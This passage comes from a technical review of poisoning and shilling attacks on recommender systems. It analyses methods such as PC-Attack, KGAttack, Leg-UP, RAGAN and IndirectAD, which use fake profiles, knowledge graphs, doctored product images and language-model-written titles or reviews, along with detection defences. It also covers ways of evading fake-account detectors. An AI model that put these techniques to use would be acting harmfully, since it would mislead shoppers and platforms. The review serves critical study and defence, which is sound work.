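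PC-Attack's worst result came on the tools data, against a neural recommender called NCF. It got the target item into the top 50 for 20% of users, compared with 90% for the old bandwagon attack and 88% for the random attack. Zeng and colleagues write that PC-Attack is not far behind when it doesn't come first, but that isn't true here. Missing data seems to explain most of the gap, because a version with the full table reached 77%. Across all 21 comparisons, though, the full table improved PC-Attack's result in only 11 and made it worse in ten.

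The good results on FilmTrust also warrant some caution. The dataset has 780 users and 721 films, so 50 fake profiles equal 6.4% of the users, and a list of 50 films covers about 7% of the catalogue. On one of the seven recommenders, every attack scored between 0.971 and 0.975. Zeng and colleagues don't report hit ratios before the attacks, so some of these target films may already have been on most people's lists.

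*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) can help check which of the identical columns for AUSH and the segment attack is wrong, because it reports different scores for the two attacks on the same Amazon datasets, also with 50 fake accounts and lists of 50. For NCF on tools, it gives 0.804 for AUSH and 0.717 for the segment attack. The shared score of 0.8038 matches AUSH, which suggests that somebody copied the AUSH column over the other. But on car products with LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, the shared score of 0.1361 matches the segment attack (0.136) and not AUSH (0.152). The comparison therefore doesn't establish which column is right, or whether the same column is wrong throughout. The error doesn't affect PC-Attack's own scores, but it could affect its ranking against the other attacks.

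The source platform's contribution is hard to determine, and it varied with the target. When FilmTrust was the target, it made little difference whether the encoder had trained on Yelp, car products or tools. With NCF as the recommender, for instance, the hit ratios were 0.954, 0.907 and 0.927 respectively. The source mattered more when car products were the target. An encoder trained on tools did worse than one trained on Yelp against all seven recommenders, with hit ratios of 0.366 and 0.648 on NCF, even though tools and car products both come from Amazon. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the Yelp dataset, which has about four times as many interactions.

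These tests compare one source with another, but none of them runs PC-Attack with an untrained encoder, which would show how much an attacker gains from having another platform's data. Much of the attack's effect might come from the part of the target's own data that PC-Attack collects.

The attack's success depends on the item where data collection starts, which by default is the most popular one. On FilmTrust, starting from a random item worked nearly as well, but starting from an item with three or fewer interactions worked much worse. Such an item has few users, and they lead to few other items, so the attacker runs out of data long before reaching the 10% limit.

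PC-Attack was hard to detect on FilmTrust, where a detector found about 3% of its fake accounts, compared with 8% to 27% for the other attacks. On the two Amazon datasets, the detector found less than 11% of the fake accounts from any attack, including the random one. The low detection there is better explained by the detector, or by how little data it had, than by PC-Attack itself.

### What the attacker needs

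CopyAttack needs no data from the target's other users, but the source must meet several conditions. The first is that it shares enough items with the target. Flixster had 83% of the films in the MovieLens 10M target, Netflix had 62% of those in the 20M target, and Amazon's data had 45% of the Book-Crossing books. Fan and colleagues assume that the overlap is "sufficiently large", but they don't vary it to find the minimum. The Book-Crossing test suggests that fewer than half the items can be enough, though the attacker couldn't have promoted the other 55% because no one in the source data had them.

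The attacker also has to recognise the same item on both platforms. Fan and colleagues matched films by name for one pair of datasets and by name and year for the other. They matched books by year and ISBN, a standard identifier printed on most books. Matching is easy enough for films and books, apart from remakes and new editions. It would be harder for clothes or phone chargers, which may have different names and photographs in every shop. A wrong match puts an unrelated item into the fake history and may link the target item to the wrong audience.

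The histories must be fairly complete. Clipping uses the order in which people watched things, so a list of each film's fans without dates would not be enough. A few public datasets include this detail, but they become outdated. The Netflix data stops in 2005, so it can't be used to promote a film made since. A rival platform has much better data, and Fan and colleagues suggest Taobao against JD.com, or Amazon against eBay, as possible cases. Ordinary sellers on these sites can't see such records. Fan and colleagues also suggest that a company with separate shops in several countries could copy histories between them to test its own defences, which would avoid the problem of access.

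PC-Attack relaxes nearly all of these conditions. The source can be any large public dataset, however old, and nobody has to match items. But the attacker needs up to 10% of the target's own data, while CopyAttack uses none. That is fewer than 3,000 interactions for FilmTrust, but it would be more than six million for a platform with as many ratings as the Netflix dataset.

Collecting even a useful part of a site's data can be difficult. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested what an attacker with no prior information could learn by crawling, or automatically visiting a site's pages and recording their contents. The attacker could identify up to 65% of the similarities between users on a medium-sized dataset and up to 90% on a small one. This was usually not enough for the standard attacks to succeed, although some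 worked on smaller datasets such as FilmTrust. The study didn't test PC-Attack, which may make better use of partial data. But PC-Attack also did best on FilmTrust, so its results there may not carry over to a larger platform.

### A newly launched product

The seller with the strongest reason to attack often has a new item to sell. For example, a small publisher might release a first novel on Monday and want a bookshop to recommend it by Friday.

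CopyAttack can't promote an item that nobody on the source platform has interacted with, because its mask removes every user whose history lacks the target item and so leaves no one to copy. Fan and colleagues leave such items to future work, as does the paper on CopyAttack+. The target films in their experiments had fewer than ten interactions on MovieLens, but they were not new, since some Flixster or Netflix users had already watched them and given them five stars.

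The contrastive-learning method of Agate and colleagues is a little more flexible because it can choose users who lack the target item and add it to their histories. But it finds these users by their similarity to others who have the item, so it needs at least a few who do. If the publisher had released the novel on the source platform a month earlier, both methods might have some readers to copy, though probably few. The attacker would also need the source platform's data from that month.

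PC-Attack doesn't require the novel to be on any other platform, but it does require users on the target platform who have it, because one of its two adjustments makes those users look similar to everyone else. On Monday morning there are no such users, so the attacker has nothing to adjust. The publisher could buy the book with a few fake accounts and treat those as its readers. This might work, but the accounts would provide no information about who actually likes the book, and Zeng and colleagues don't test this approach.

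A person would probably instead copy the histories of readers who liked a similar novel and add the new one. A person or program then has to choose the similar novel. User histories can't help with that choice when the new book has no readers, but its genre, subject and publisher's description can, and all of them are public before the first copy is sold.

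## Item metadata and knowledge graphs

The facts about every other book in the shop are also public, so the publisher of the new novel can look for similar books and put them in fake profiles. KGAttack, which Chen and colleagues tested on PinSage, automates this search with a knowledge graph and then uses the platform's recommendations to learn which choices work.

### How KGAttack builds a profile

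A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, such as (*Avatar*, director, James Cameron). For the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, the target in Chen and colleagues' example, the graph might contain these two triples:

(*Pirates of the Caribbean* 5, producer, Jerry Bruckheimer)
(*Pirates of the Caribbean* 1, producer, Jerry Bruckheimer)

Two links therefore connect the films, one from the fifth film to the producer and one from the producer to the first film. A program can use a graph to find thousands of other connections like this.

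KGAttack first runs TransE, an existing method that gives every item, person and relation a vector, or list of numbers. TransE adjusts the vectors until, for true triples,

film + producer relation ≈ producer

Training pushes the two sides of a false triple apart until the gap between them is larger than for true triples by a set margin. Films that share a producer, several actors and a genre tend to get similar vectors. A graph neural network then adjusts each item's vector to reflect its neighbours in the graph. Another network processes the unfinished fake profile in order and summarises it as a single vector, which helps the program decide what to add next.

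The profile starts with only the target item. To add each new item, the program picks an anchor from the items already in the profile, then picks the new item from a pool of candidates within two links of that anchor. (Here "anchor" means the starting point of a search, though Yang and colleagues use "anchor item" for item A itself.) In the MovieLens test, the program chooses from a pool of 200 films instead of all 3,532.

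At first, the only possible anchor is the fifth *Pirates* film. If the program adds *Armageddon*, which Bruckheimer also produced, that film can become the next anchor and bring in candidates with no direct connection to pirates. Chen and colleagues allow this because the target's own facts may not lead to the best items. A setting controls how often the program can choose the anchor freely rather than must return to the target.

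A finished profile has 16 items, or four in most of the music tests. As in CopyAttack, the program checks 50 probe accounts after every three profiles and uses the hit ratio as its reward. A run of 75 profiles therefore needs 125 accounts, including the probes, and 25 checks that collect 1,250 recommendation lists. The attack still needs a lot of feedback even though the facts about items are free.

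### Results on films, books and music

Chen and colleagues used data from MovieLens-1M, Book-Crossing and Last.FM (a music service), and took their facts from Satori, Microsoft's knowledge base. In each dataset, they attacked ten items that each had fewer than ten interactions. The table gives HR@20 in the frozen-model test, including results for PoisonRec, which learns from the same kind of feedback but doesn't use metadata.

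| How the attacker makes the profiles | MovieLens-1M | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.000 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Target item plus random items | 0.464 | 0.706 | 0.242 |
| Target item plus random linked items | 0.398 | 0.862 | 0.282 |
| PoisonRec | 0.610 | 0.930 | 0.442 |
| PoisonRec with the knowledge graph | 0.628 | 0.930 | 0.438 |
| KGAttack | 0.672 | 0.934 | 0.452 |

As in the CopyAttack experiments, the target item competed with only 100 randomly sampled items, so a high score doesn't mean it would reach real top-20 lists. On MovieLens, KGAttack's hit ratio falls from 0.672 to 0.184 when the list is cut from 20 items to ten, so most of its successes were between 11th and 20th place out of about 100. The probe accounts' lists came from the same kind of sample, so the program's rewards were also easier to get than on a real platform.

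Chen and colleagues also ran retraining tests on NeuMF and on KGCN, a recommender that itself uses a knowledge graph. They report that KGAttack beat almost every other attack, but they show the results only as charts. Metadata helped more against KGCN than against NeuMF, which makes sense because the attacker and KGCN used the same facts.

### What the metadata adds to feedback

Metadata adds little once the attacker has feedback. KGAttack's hit ratio is higher than PoisonRec's by 0.062 on films, 0.010 on music and 0.004 on books. Nearly all the attacks' hit ratios are multiples of 0.002, which would be consistent with 500 tests per score. If so, KGAttack succeeded in only two more tests than PoisonRec on books.

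KGAttack's lead on films is larger, but it depends on how many links may separate a candidate from the anchor. KGAttack scored 0.672 with a limit of two links, 0.514 with three and 0.608 with four. The last two scores are lower than PoisonRec's. The experimenters could try all three limits and report the best result, which an attacker on a live platform could not easily do.

The ablations, in which Chen and colleagues removed one part of KGAttack at a time, are also hard to interpret. On films, the hit ratio fell to 0.598 without TransE, 0.630 without the graph neural network, 0.628 without the candidate pool and 0.532 without the choice of anchor. The versions without TransE and without the choice of anchor did worse than PoisonRec, even though they still used metadata. The version without the candidate pool scored exactly the same as PoisonRec with the knowledge graph on all three datasets,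 so these may be the same experiment under two names. Chen and colleagues used ten target items per dataset and did not report variation between runs, so it's difficult to say which part matters most.

Metadata is more useful to an attacker who gets no feedback. On books, choosing at random from linked items instead of from all items raised the hit ratio from 0.706 to 0.862, about 70% of the improvement that PoisonRec achieved with 25 rounds of checking. On music the gain was much smaller, and on films the linked items did worse than random ones (0.398 against 0.464). Chen and colleagues suggest that the film graph has too many entities. The average film has about 300 neighbours two links away, compared with 24 for a book, and many of those links may reflect little more than a shared genre, such as drama.

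### Giving rare links more weight

*Empowering shilling attacks with Katz and Exclusivity-based relatedness* tries to deal with this problem, again without feedback. It takes the random, average and bandwagon attacks and draws their filler items from the quarter of the catalogue most similar to the target. The facts come from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. An earlier method, SAShA, measured similarity by how many facts two items have in common. One of the newer measures gives more weight to unusual links. For a link from X to Y,

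exclusivity = 1 / (links of that type from X + links of that type to Y − 1)

Suppose a film has one director, who made five films. The exclusivity of that link is 1/(1 + 5 − 1) = 1/5. If the film has three genres and shares one of them with 499 other films, the exclusivity of that genre link is 1/(3 + 500 − 1) = 1/502. Sharing the director therefore counts about a hundred times as much as sharing that genre.

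The improvements were mostly small. On Yahoo!Movies, with fake accounts equal to 2.5% of users and a user-based recommender, HR@10 was 0.362 for the ordinary random attack and 0.390 for the best version with metadata. The ordinary average attack, which requires knowing the items' average ratings, reached 0.412, so public metadata closed a little over half the gap between the two ordinary attacks. (The results label the ordinary attacks "No Attack", but their scores rise with the number of fake accounts, so the label seems to be a mistake.) Metadata didn't improve the bandwagon attack on LibraryThing, a book site, perhaps because popular items already filled half of each fake profile.

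The best measure of similarity also depended on the attack. Excluding the neural recommender, where most scores were close to zero, SAShA's measure made the random attack worse in all 27 comparisons on Yahoo!Movies and the average attack better in all 27. An attacker who couldn't test the profiles first would have trouble predicting which measure would work best.

### Where the facts run out

Metadata is still the easiest external knowledge to get. Shops publish titles, makers, prices and casts because customers need them to decide what to buy. Privacy settings don't hide this information, since it describes items and not users. An attacker can even use it without a dataset, as in the segment attack on horror fans.

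Even if an attacker can access a catalogue, a knowledge graph may cover only part of it. The graphs that Chen and colleagues used included 64% of the films, 22% of the Last.FM items and less than 5% of the books. A target outside the graph has no links to follow, so KGAttack can't build a candidate pool around it. Chen and colleagues don't say whether all their target items were in the graph. If they were, the high scores on Book-Crossing apply only to the small part of the catalogue that the graph covers, which probably includes the better-known books.

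The attacker also has to match each item to its entry in the knowledge graph. Both studies used matches that other researchers had already published. A phone charger from an obscure brand may have no entry in any public graph. The attacker could instead use the shop's own categories and specifications, which might at least show which phones the charger fits.

Related items are harder still to find for user-generated content. A home video or a second-hand coat is usually one of a kind, and its only description may be whatever its owner typed, which can be vague or false. But if the recommender relies on that description, the owner may be able to influence recommendations just by changing it.

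### Editing one's own item

Anyone can read a product page, but only certain people can edit it. A seller who rewrites a title or replaces a photograph is supplying part of the recommender's input, not using external knowledge. This attack needs no fake profiles, but it works only on recommenders that use text or images. The attacker also can't directly demote a rival's product, because the rival controls that page.

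Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2020), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, study a seller who makes tiny changes to a product photo. Many recommenders that use images first pass them through a publicly available image model, which turns each photo into a list of features. The attacker doesn't know how the recommender uses those features, but can split the problem into two parts:

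effect of a pixel on the score = effect of the features on the score × effect of the pixel on the features

The public image model gives the second part. To estimate the first, the attacker uploads many slightly different versions of the photo and reads the score or rank that the item gets for a probe account. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that should raise the score. Cohen and colleagues repeat this up to 20 times, after which noise starts to show on the white background. Their attack needs far fewer queries than one that tests the pixels directly, but the attacker still has to replace the photo many times.

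A platform could stop this for established products by not letting sellers change images once customers have interacted with an item. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) suggests this rule and therefore concentrates on new items, whose first image the seller can still choose. Its two more realistic attackers know of at least one product that sells well, the "hook item", and use it to raise their own product's ranking. One also knows the public image model, while the other has only general knowledge of the market. Liu and Larson found that common defences, including image compression, did not remove the danger.

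Compression was a much better defence in a simulation of a short-video platform, which also rescaled and sometimes cropped the uploads. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the pixels of new videos with full knowledge of the model. This put a video in the top 500 for 91.5% of targeted users without processing, but for only 0.6% after it. Visible changes, namely captions on the cover, stickers and hashtags, still worked after processing. They moved a video up the ranking by an average of 32% of the catalogue and raised the share of targeted users with it in their top 500 from 1.5% to 15.2%.

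Wang and colleagues chose captions and hashtags to suit particular audiences, such as people who watch gaming videos. This gained 32 points, but the same search with random words gained 25.7. Knowing what the audience likes therefore added fairly little, and most of the gain came from finding visible edits that the recommender weighted too heavily. The attacker could test 200 edits and read exact scores, which real creators can rarely do. Edits chosen on a surrogate model still gained 24 points, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on those scores.

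Text is easier to change than images. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024), the seller can rewrite only the descriptions of their own products. The seller can collect other products' descriptions to train a language model, and needs to see either a ranked list or the product's rank. Small language models trained to raise this rank were more effective than large ones given a few examples, but the large ones wrote more natural text.

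Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, changed only product titles. Their main target was RecFormer, which uses a language model to read the titles in a person's history. On Amazon beauty products, replacing an average of 3.7 words with similar ones raised the share of users who had the product in their top 50 recommendations from 0.46% to 2.84%. The attack took about 104 queries per title. Adding words such as "amazing" and "perfect" lowered exposure on two of the three datasets and made no difference on the third, although Zhang and colleagues say that even this simple method helps to some extent.

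Fake profiles had almost no effect on RecFormer in the same study, presumably because it relies more on the text of titles than on purchase histories. But the altered titles worked on another recommender only if it used the same underlying language model. A seller who doesn't know which model the shop uses would have to query the shop's own recommender, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is difficult on a large live system.

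### Using metadata for defence

Since sellers can change titles more easily than products, a platform can give titles less influence. Wang and colleagues rank new videos mainly by their frames, after masking any text, and let the cover and title change the score by no more than a fixed amount. When this limit was small, the attack's gain fell from 29.2 to 5.4 points. The share of relevant new videos in users' top 100 also rose from 11% to 17%, though accuracy didn't improve on a second dataset. A creator could still copy footage from a popular video, and replacing half the frames gained about 24 points.

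Another option is to have a language model clean up suspicious titles. Zhang and colleagues found that this removed most of the effect of deliberate misspellings and added punctuation. It was much less effective against word substitutions, probably because a title such as "gentle face wash" looks fine whether or not the seller chose "gentle" to fool the recommender.

Metadata can also help detect fake profiles. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out accounts that closely resemble another account or contain unusually many unpopular items. It then uses a language model to assess, from the titles and descriptions in each suspicious history, whether a real person might have chosen those items. A history of unrelated items may look odd even if its statistics are normal.

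The final version uses a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on examples of real and fake users. Averaged over six attacks, including PoisonRec, it detected 99.4% to 100% of the fake accounts, depending on the dataset. It wrongly flagged 0.07% of real users on MovieLens-1M and 0.51% on Amazon clothing. The tests had one fake account for every hundred real ones. At that ratio and the clothing error rate, a shop with 10,000 real customers would correctly flag about 100 fake accounts and wrongly flag 51 real ones. If the shop had only ten fake accounts, most of the flagged accounts would belong to real customers.

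Two attacks that were not in the training data were little better at avoiding detection, with detection rates of at least 96.7%. But Li and colleagues didn't test KGAttack or SAShA, which deliberately choose related items. A fake profile full of adventure films by the same producer could look like an ordinary fan's history, though the first filter might still catch it if several fake accounts had nearly the same films.

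## Real users' histories from the target platform

An attacker who has users' histories from the target platform doesn't need to match items across two catalogues or rely on a knowledge graph that covers the target item. The histories show which items the platform's users choose together, and they provide real accounts to imitate. Papers disagree about how many histories an outsider can get. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, assume that the attacker has every rating, which they consider reasonable because users can generally see one another's ratings. *Spattack* (2025), which studies recommenders that leave each person's data on their own device, says this assumption is often unrealistic because such data is usually sparse, scattered or protected.

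Both could be right about different services. An attacker may also get only part of the data, and some parts are much more useful than others.

### What survives in a partial copy

Suppose items A and B have 400 users each, and 200 users have both. The table shows what an attacker would see, on average, in two kinds of random sample.

| What the attacker sees | Users of A | Users of B | Users of both | A–B similarity |
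|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0.50 |
| All ratings of 30% of users | 120 | 120 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 30% of all users' ratings | 120 | 120 | 18 | 0.15 |

The two samples contain the same amount of data, but the second preserves far fewer pairs. It keeps both of a person's ratings for two items only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If only ten people have both items, the first sample keeps about three of them and the second about one. Every similarity shrinks by the same factor on average, so the attacker can still tell which items are closest to A, but with less certainty.

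An attacker can also collect the histories of the target item's users first, then those of other people who share items with them. This finds the most relevant histories first, but it reveals little about people with quite different tastes and finds nothing for an item with no users yet.

The data may also be wrong or old. A platform can alter some records to protect privacy before releasing them, which creates false links between items. An outdated copy is incomplete, but its links come from real users.

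### How Leg-UP imitates real users

Leg-UP, the method of Lin and colleagues, starts with the full table. For each fake account, it picks a real user at random as a template and keeps a limited number of items from that user's history. On MovieLens 100K, it makes 50 fake profiles with up to 90 films each.

A neural network called the generator then sets each fake user's star ratings. It compresses the template's ratings into a short list of numbers and expands this list into a preference between 0 and 1 for each item. It then turns preferences into stars using cut-off points it learns separately for each fake user, so a preference of 0.85 might become five stars from a generous user and four from a picky one.

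Cut-offs make the generator hard to train, because a small change in a preference usually leaves the number of stars the same and so doesn't show which direction is better. During training, Leg-UP therefore replaces each sudden jump in the rating with sloping lines.

The generator learns from two other models. One is the discriminator, the half of a generative adversarial network that looks for fakes, which the generator learns to fool. The other is a surrogate model, which uses matrix factorization and trains on the real ratings together with the current fake ones. It provides an estimate of how well the attack would work:

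attack loss = − sum over real users of log(e^(score of target item) / sum over all items of e^(score of item))

For each user, the fraction lies between 0 and 1. When the target item scores far above every other item, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. Leg-UP repeatedly updates the discriminator, the surrogate and the generator. Calculating exactly how a fake rating affects the surrogate would require a record of every step in the surrogate's training, so Leg-UP approximates the effect using only the last step.

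Lin and colleagues tested this on seven datasets and six recommenders, with 50 fake profiles and five randomly chosen target items per dataset. They retrained each recommender from scratch after adding the profiles. Leg-UP had the highest HR@10 in 30 of the 42 cases. The old segment attack had the highest in eight and was in the top two in 28. For six of the datasets, the segment attack's selected items were just popular ones, so an attacker with very little data could often come second to one with the full table.

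Lin and colleagues say they removed users with fewer than 15 ratings because such users are too easy to influence. But the users in their dataset of Amazon car products average only seven ratings, so they can't have applied this rule there.

### AUSH and TrialAttack

AUSH, an earlier method from the same group, also uses templates and a discriminator but has no surrogate. Its generator is trained to reproduce the template's ratings, which makes the profiles realistic but doesn't directly make them effective. It also uses the same cut-offs for everyone. Leg-UP had the higher hit ratio in 12 of 18 comparisons with AUSH, but AUSH did better against the neural recommender NeuMF on all three datasets.

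On MovieLens 100K, a detector found 36% of Leg-UP's profiles and 18% of AUSH's, though Lin and colleagues call Leg-UP's profiles "virtually undetectable". When the discriminator was removed from Leg-UP, the detector found 46%. The discriminator lowered the hit ratio in only nine of 18 comparisons, though Lin and colleagues say it usually does so.

TrialAttack, from *Triple Adversarial Learning for Influence based Poisoning Attack* (2021), trains a generator and a discriminator alongside a third part that estimates each profile's influence on recommendations. It beat earlier attacks on three datasets. Zeng and colleagues' comparison lists it as requiring the full table, but Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, list it as needing only part of it, because they chose the least demanding version of each attack. When they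 tested all three methods, Leg-UP had a higher hit ratio than TrialAttack in five of nine tests and a lower one in four, and AUSH was behind both in all nine.

Leg-UP may not need the full table either. Its templates require only 50 histories, and the surrogate and discriminator could train on a sample. Lin and colleagues don't test this, but other researchers have reduced the data available to similar attacks.

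### Reducing the data

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) attacks matrix factorization. Its method estimates how much removing each real user would change the predictions for the target item. It then selects the 400 most influential users and chooses fake ratings that should get the item into those users' recommendation lists. With full knowledge of the system and about 58 fake accounts (0.5% of users), the attack raised HR@10 on Yelp data from 0.0015 to 0.2262.

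In Fang and colleagues' test with partial data, the attacker starts at the target item and works outwards through the table until reaching a set limit. The attacker still knows that the recommender uses matrix factorization, but not how many numbers it gives each user and item. Fang and colleagues report that the attack improved with more data and that guessing this setting wrong made little difference. They show the results only in a chart, so it's hard to tell exactly how fast success fell with less data. The order in which the attacker sees the data also helps the attack, because a random sample of the same size might contain few of the target item's users.

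Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) give exact figures for random samples in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. They attacked NeuMF on MovieLens-1M with about 300 fake accounts, equal to 5% of the users. Their attack trains a surrogate model, uses it to predict which items each fake user would rate highly, and chooses the filler items from these predictions. Each fake user rates 30 items besides the target.

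With the full table, the attack raised HR@10 for randomly chosen films from 0.0017 to 0.0099. It reached 0.0092 with 30% of the ratings and 0.0091 with all the ratings of 30% of users, while the random attack reached 0.0069. Among 6,040 users, these figures correspond to about ten people without an attack, 60 with the full table, 55 or 56 with partial data and 42 with random fillers. Partial data was nearly as effective as the full table, but even the full table helped little. With 300 fake accounts, it reached about 18 more people than random fillers did.

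The differences may also be partly due to chance. The bandwagon attack's score fell from 0.0080 with the full table to 0.0060 with 30% of the ratings, even though 300,000 random ratings should be plenty to identify the most popular films. If the score can change by 0.002 for no clear reason, the gap between 0.0099 and 0.0092 is too small to interpret. Huang and colleagues averaged over 30 training runs but used only five random target films on this dataset.

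*Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of RAPU, an attack designed for data that is wrong as well as incomplete. One uses a statistical model to find users and items whose records seem complete and largely unaltered, and bases the fake profiles on these. The other works backwards from the recommendations the attacker wants to the fake ratings that might produce them, with simple rules to handle missing or altered records. The first version makes sense only if the platform has distorted some records more than others, because otherwise there are no cleaner records to find. Zeng and colleagues object that attacks designed for incomplete data still require a large amount of it.

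### Adding written reviews

Yang and colleagues' RAGAN uses part of the target platform's data to produce fake profiles with both ratings and reviews. When choosing templates, it gives priority to users who have long histories and have chosen items similar to the target item, but not yet the target item itself. A generator then produces the ratings, much as in Leg-UP.

To write each review, RAGAN compares product photos to find similar items, then retrieves real reviews of them with the same number of stars. It selects three by different people, giving priority to those that closely match the product description. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives these as examples with a style instruction, such as to write as someone who cares about price. A surrogate model that takes reviews as input estimates how well the whole profile would work, and a detector helps make it look real.

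The reviews can matter even when the target recommender doesn't use text. When Yang and colleagues removed the example reviews, HR@10 on Amazon musical instruments fell from 0.6313 to 0.5581 for WRMF, a matrix-factorization recommender that uses only ratings. The effect must therefore be indirect. Better reviews may improve the surrogate's feedback, which then leads to better ratings.

Yang and colleagues present RAGAN as an attack for people with partial data, but in their main experiments they give it all the data. They report only one test with less, in which RAGAN gets half. The table compares this test with those by Huang and colleagues. The last column shows how much of the full-data attack's lead over the random attack remained with less data.

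| Test | Random attack | Partial data | Full data | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMF, films, 30% of ratings | 0.0069 | 0.0092 | 0.0099 | 77% |
| NeuMF, films, 30% of users | 0.0069 | 0.0091 | 0.0099 | 73% |
| WRMF, instruments, half the data | 0.2649 | 0.5784 | 0.6313 | 86% |
| LightGCN, instruments, half the data | 0.0602 | 0.2199 | 0.2569 | 81% |
| WRMF, Yelp, half the data | 0.0939 | 0.2383 | 0.2494 | 93% |

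Success falls slowly in this range. Losing half the data reduces the lead by between 7% and 19%, and losing 70% reduces it by about a quarter. PC-Attack also gained little from having the full table instead of 10% of it. None of these tests covers an attacker with 1% or 0.1% of the data, which is a more likely share on a large platform.

It's also unclear whether the share of users' histories matters or the number. The 30% of MovieLens users in the test by Huang and colleagues come to about 1,800 people. On a platform with 100 million users, 30% would be 30 million histories, which no ordinary seller could collect, but collecting 1,800 might be possible. An opinion poll of 1,800 people works about as well for a country as for a city, and 1,800 histories might likewise show how similar two popular items are about as well on a large platform as on a small one. But large platforms also have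 far larger catalogues, so a particular obscure item may not appear in any of the 1,800 histories. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the number of visible histories fixed while increasing the size of the platform.

### Promoting an item with five or ten accounts

IndirectAD, the method of Mao and colleagues that uses a trigger item, also assumes partial data, but its main aim is to reduce the number of fake accounts. Its profiles start with random items plus the target and the trigger. It then adjusts them on a surrogate to reduce

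total loss = α × loss for the target item + (1 − α) × loss for the trigger item

α sets how much effort goes into promoting the target directly. Mao and colleagues use 0.5, but varying it from 0.1 to 0.9 makes little difference.

The surrogate trains on only half of a dataset's users, while the target recommender trains on all of them plus the fake profiles. The table gives the number of fake accounts in each attack and the HR@20 for WRMF before and after it.

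| Dataset | Real users | Smaller attack | HR@20 | Larger attack | HR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 5 accounts | 0 → 0.38% | 10 accounts | 0 → 1.14% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 4 accounts | 0.01% → 0.03% | 9 accounts | 0.01% → 0.73% |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 7 accounts | 0 → 0.83% | 15 accounts | 0 → 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1 account | 5.82% → 6.20% | 3 accounts | 5.36% → 6.51% |

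Mao and colleagues give the size of these attacks as 0.05% and 0.1% of users, but they count only the users in the attacker's half. Ten accounts are less than 0.05% of all the book users. On a platform with a million users, a 0.05% attack would need 500 accounts and a 1% attack would need 10,000.

The effects are also small. On Amazon books, 0.38% probably means four people out of a target audience of about 1,050 with similar tastes, although an earlier attack without a trigger reached none. When Mao and colleagues chose the target audience at random, five accounts raised HR@20 to only 0.0117%, or about one person in 8,500.

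Another test with five accounts, using the same book data and recommender and again a random audience, casts doubt on even this advantage. Averaged over several runs, IndirectAD scored 0.186% and the earlier attack 0.153%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Both scores are also far higher than in the first test, where the earlier attack scored zero. With ten accounts, IndirectAD's lead was much clearer, at 0.74% against 0.31%.

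The MovieLens results have a similar problem. The hit ratio before the attack should be the same in both columns, because there are no fake accounts yet, but it is 5.82% in one and 5.36% in the other. That difference is larger than the apparent effect of the single fake account.

The attacker can find a trigger quickly by testing only popular items. On Amazon books, testing the 50 most popular items took about four minutes and gave an HR@20 of 0.33%, while testing all 20,679 took over three hours and gave 0.36%. A best-seller list could supply most of the useful candidates, but the attacker still used data from half the platform's users to choose among them.

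Putting the same two items in every fake profile also leaves a detectable pattern. Mao and colleagues built a simple detector that checks how often a profile's items occur together elsewhere. Given one fake profile and one real one, it ranked the fake as more suspicious 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, the detector's rate fell to 61%, about the same as for the earlier attack, but the hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

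An established detector scored at most 22%, far enough below 50% to mean that it consistently rated the fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. Mao and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect the attack, but a platform that noticed the pattern could reverse the ranking and be right about 78% of the time.

Mao and colleagues say their results don't show what would happen on a large commercial platform, which might check for fake accounts, bots and unnatural timing. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure how much less effective the profiles would be with data from an unrelated platform. If that platform doesn't carry the target item or any suitable trigger, the surrogate can't score them.

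### Visible users are not a random sample

Outsiders don't get a random sample of users. They see people who write reviews, leave their profiles public or appear on the pages of popular items. A random sample would suit an attacker better, because it would keep similarities about right and the attacker could reduce the remaining error by collecting more people.

Suppose again that 200 of the 400 users of A also have B, so the true similarity is 0.5. People who have both may be keen shoppers who review a lot. If 60% of the people with both items are visible, but only 20% of the people with just one are, the attacker sees 120 people with both, 40 with only A and 40 with only B. The similarity appears to be 120/160 = 0.75. Collecting more visible users won't correct this, because people with just one item will still be underrepresented.

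This bias is unlikely to raise all similarities equally, so it could lead the attacker to choose the wrong A. Readers may be happy to review a prize-winning novel but not a book on debt or divorce. An attacker promoting a book on debt would see few of its readers, and those few might not be typical. The attack might then link the book to items that most of its likely buyers don't have.

Bias matters less if the attacker needs only one good link. A few public reviewers who like both A and the target's genre may be enough to suggest A, even if they give a poor estimate of its overall similarity to other items. Using their histories as templates for fake accounts is riskier, because keen reviewers have longer histories than most people, and a group of new accounts that all behave like them could stand out.

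The Amazon datasets record reviews, and the experimenters train the target recommender on those same reviews. A real shop also knows what people clicked on or bought but didn't review. Even an attacker with every public review would have only part of the shop's data, and that part would be skewed towards people who like to give their opinions.

The experiments also leave out many of the least active users. Mao and colleagues removed people with fewer than five interactions from three of their four datasets. An outsider would rarely see such people, but the platform still has to recommend something to them. If Lin and colleagues are right that people with short histories are especially easy to influence, an attack based on visible users could work better on them than the experiments suggest.

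## Language models as a source of knowledge about users and items

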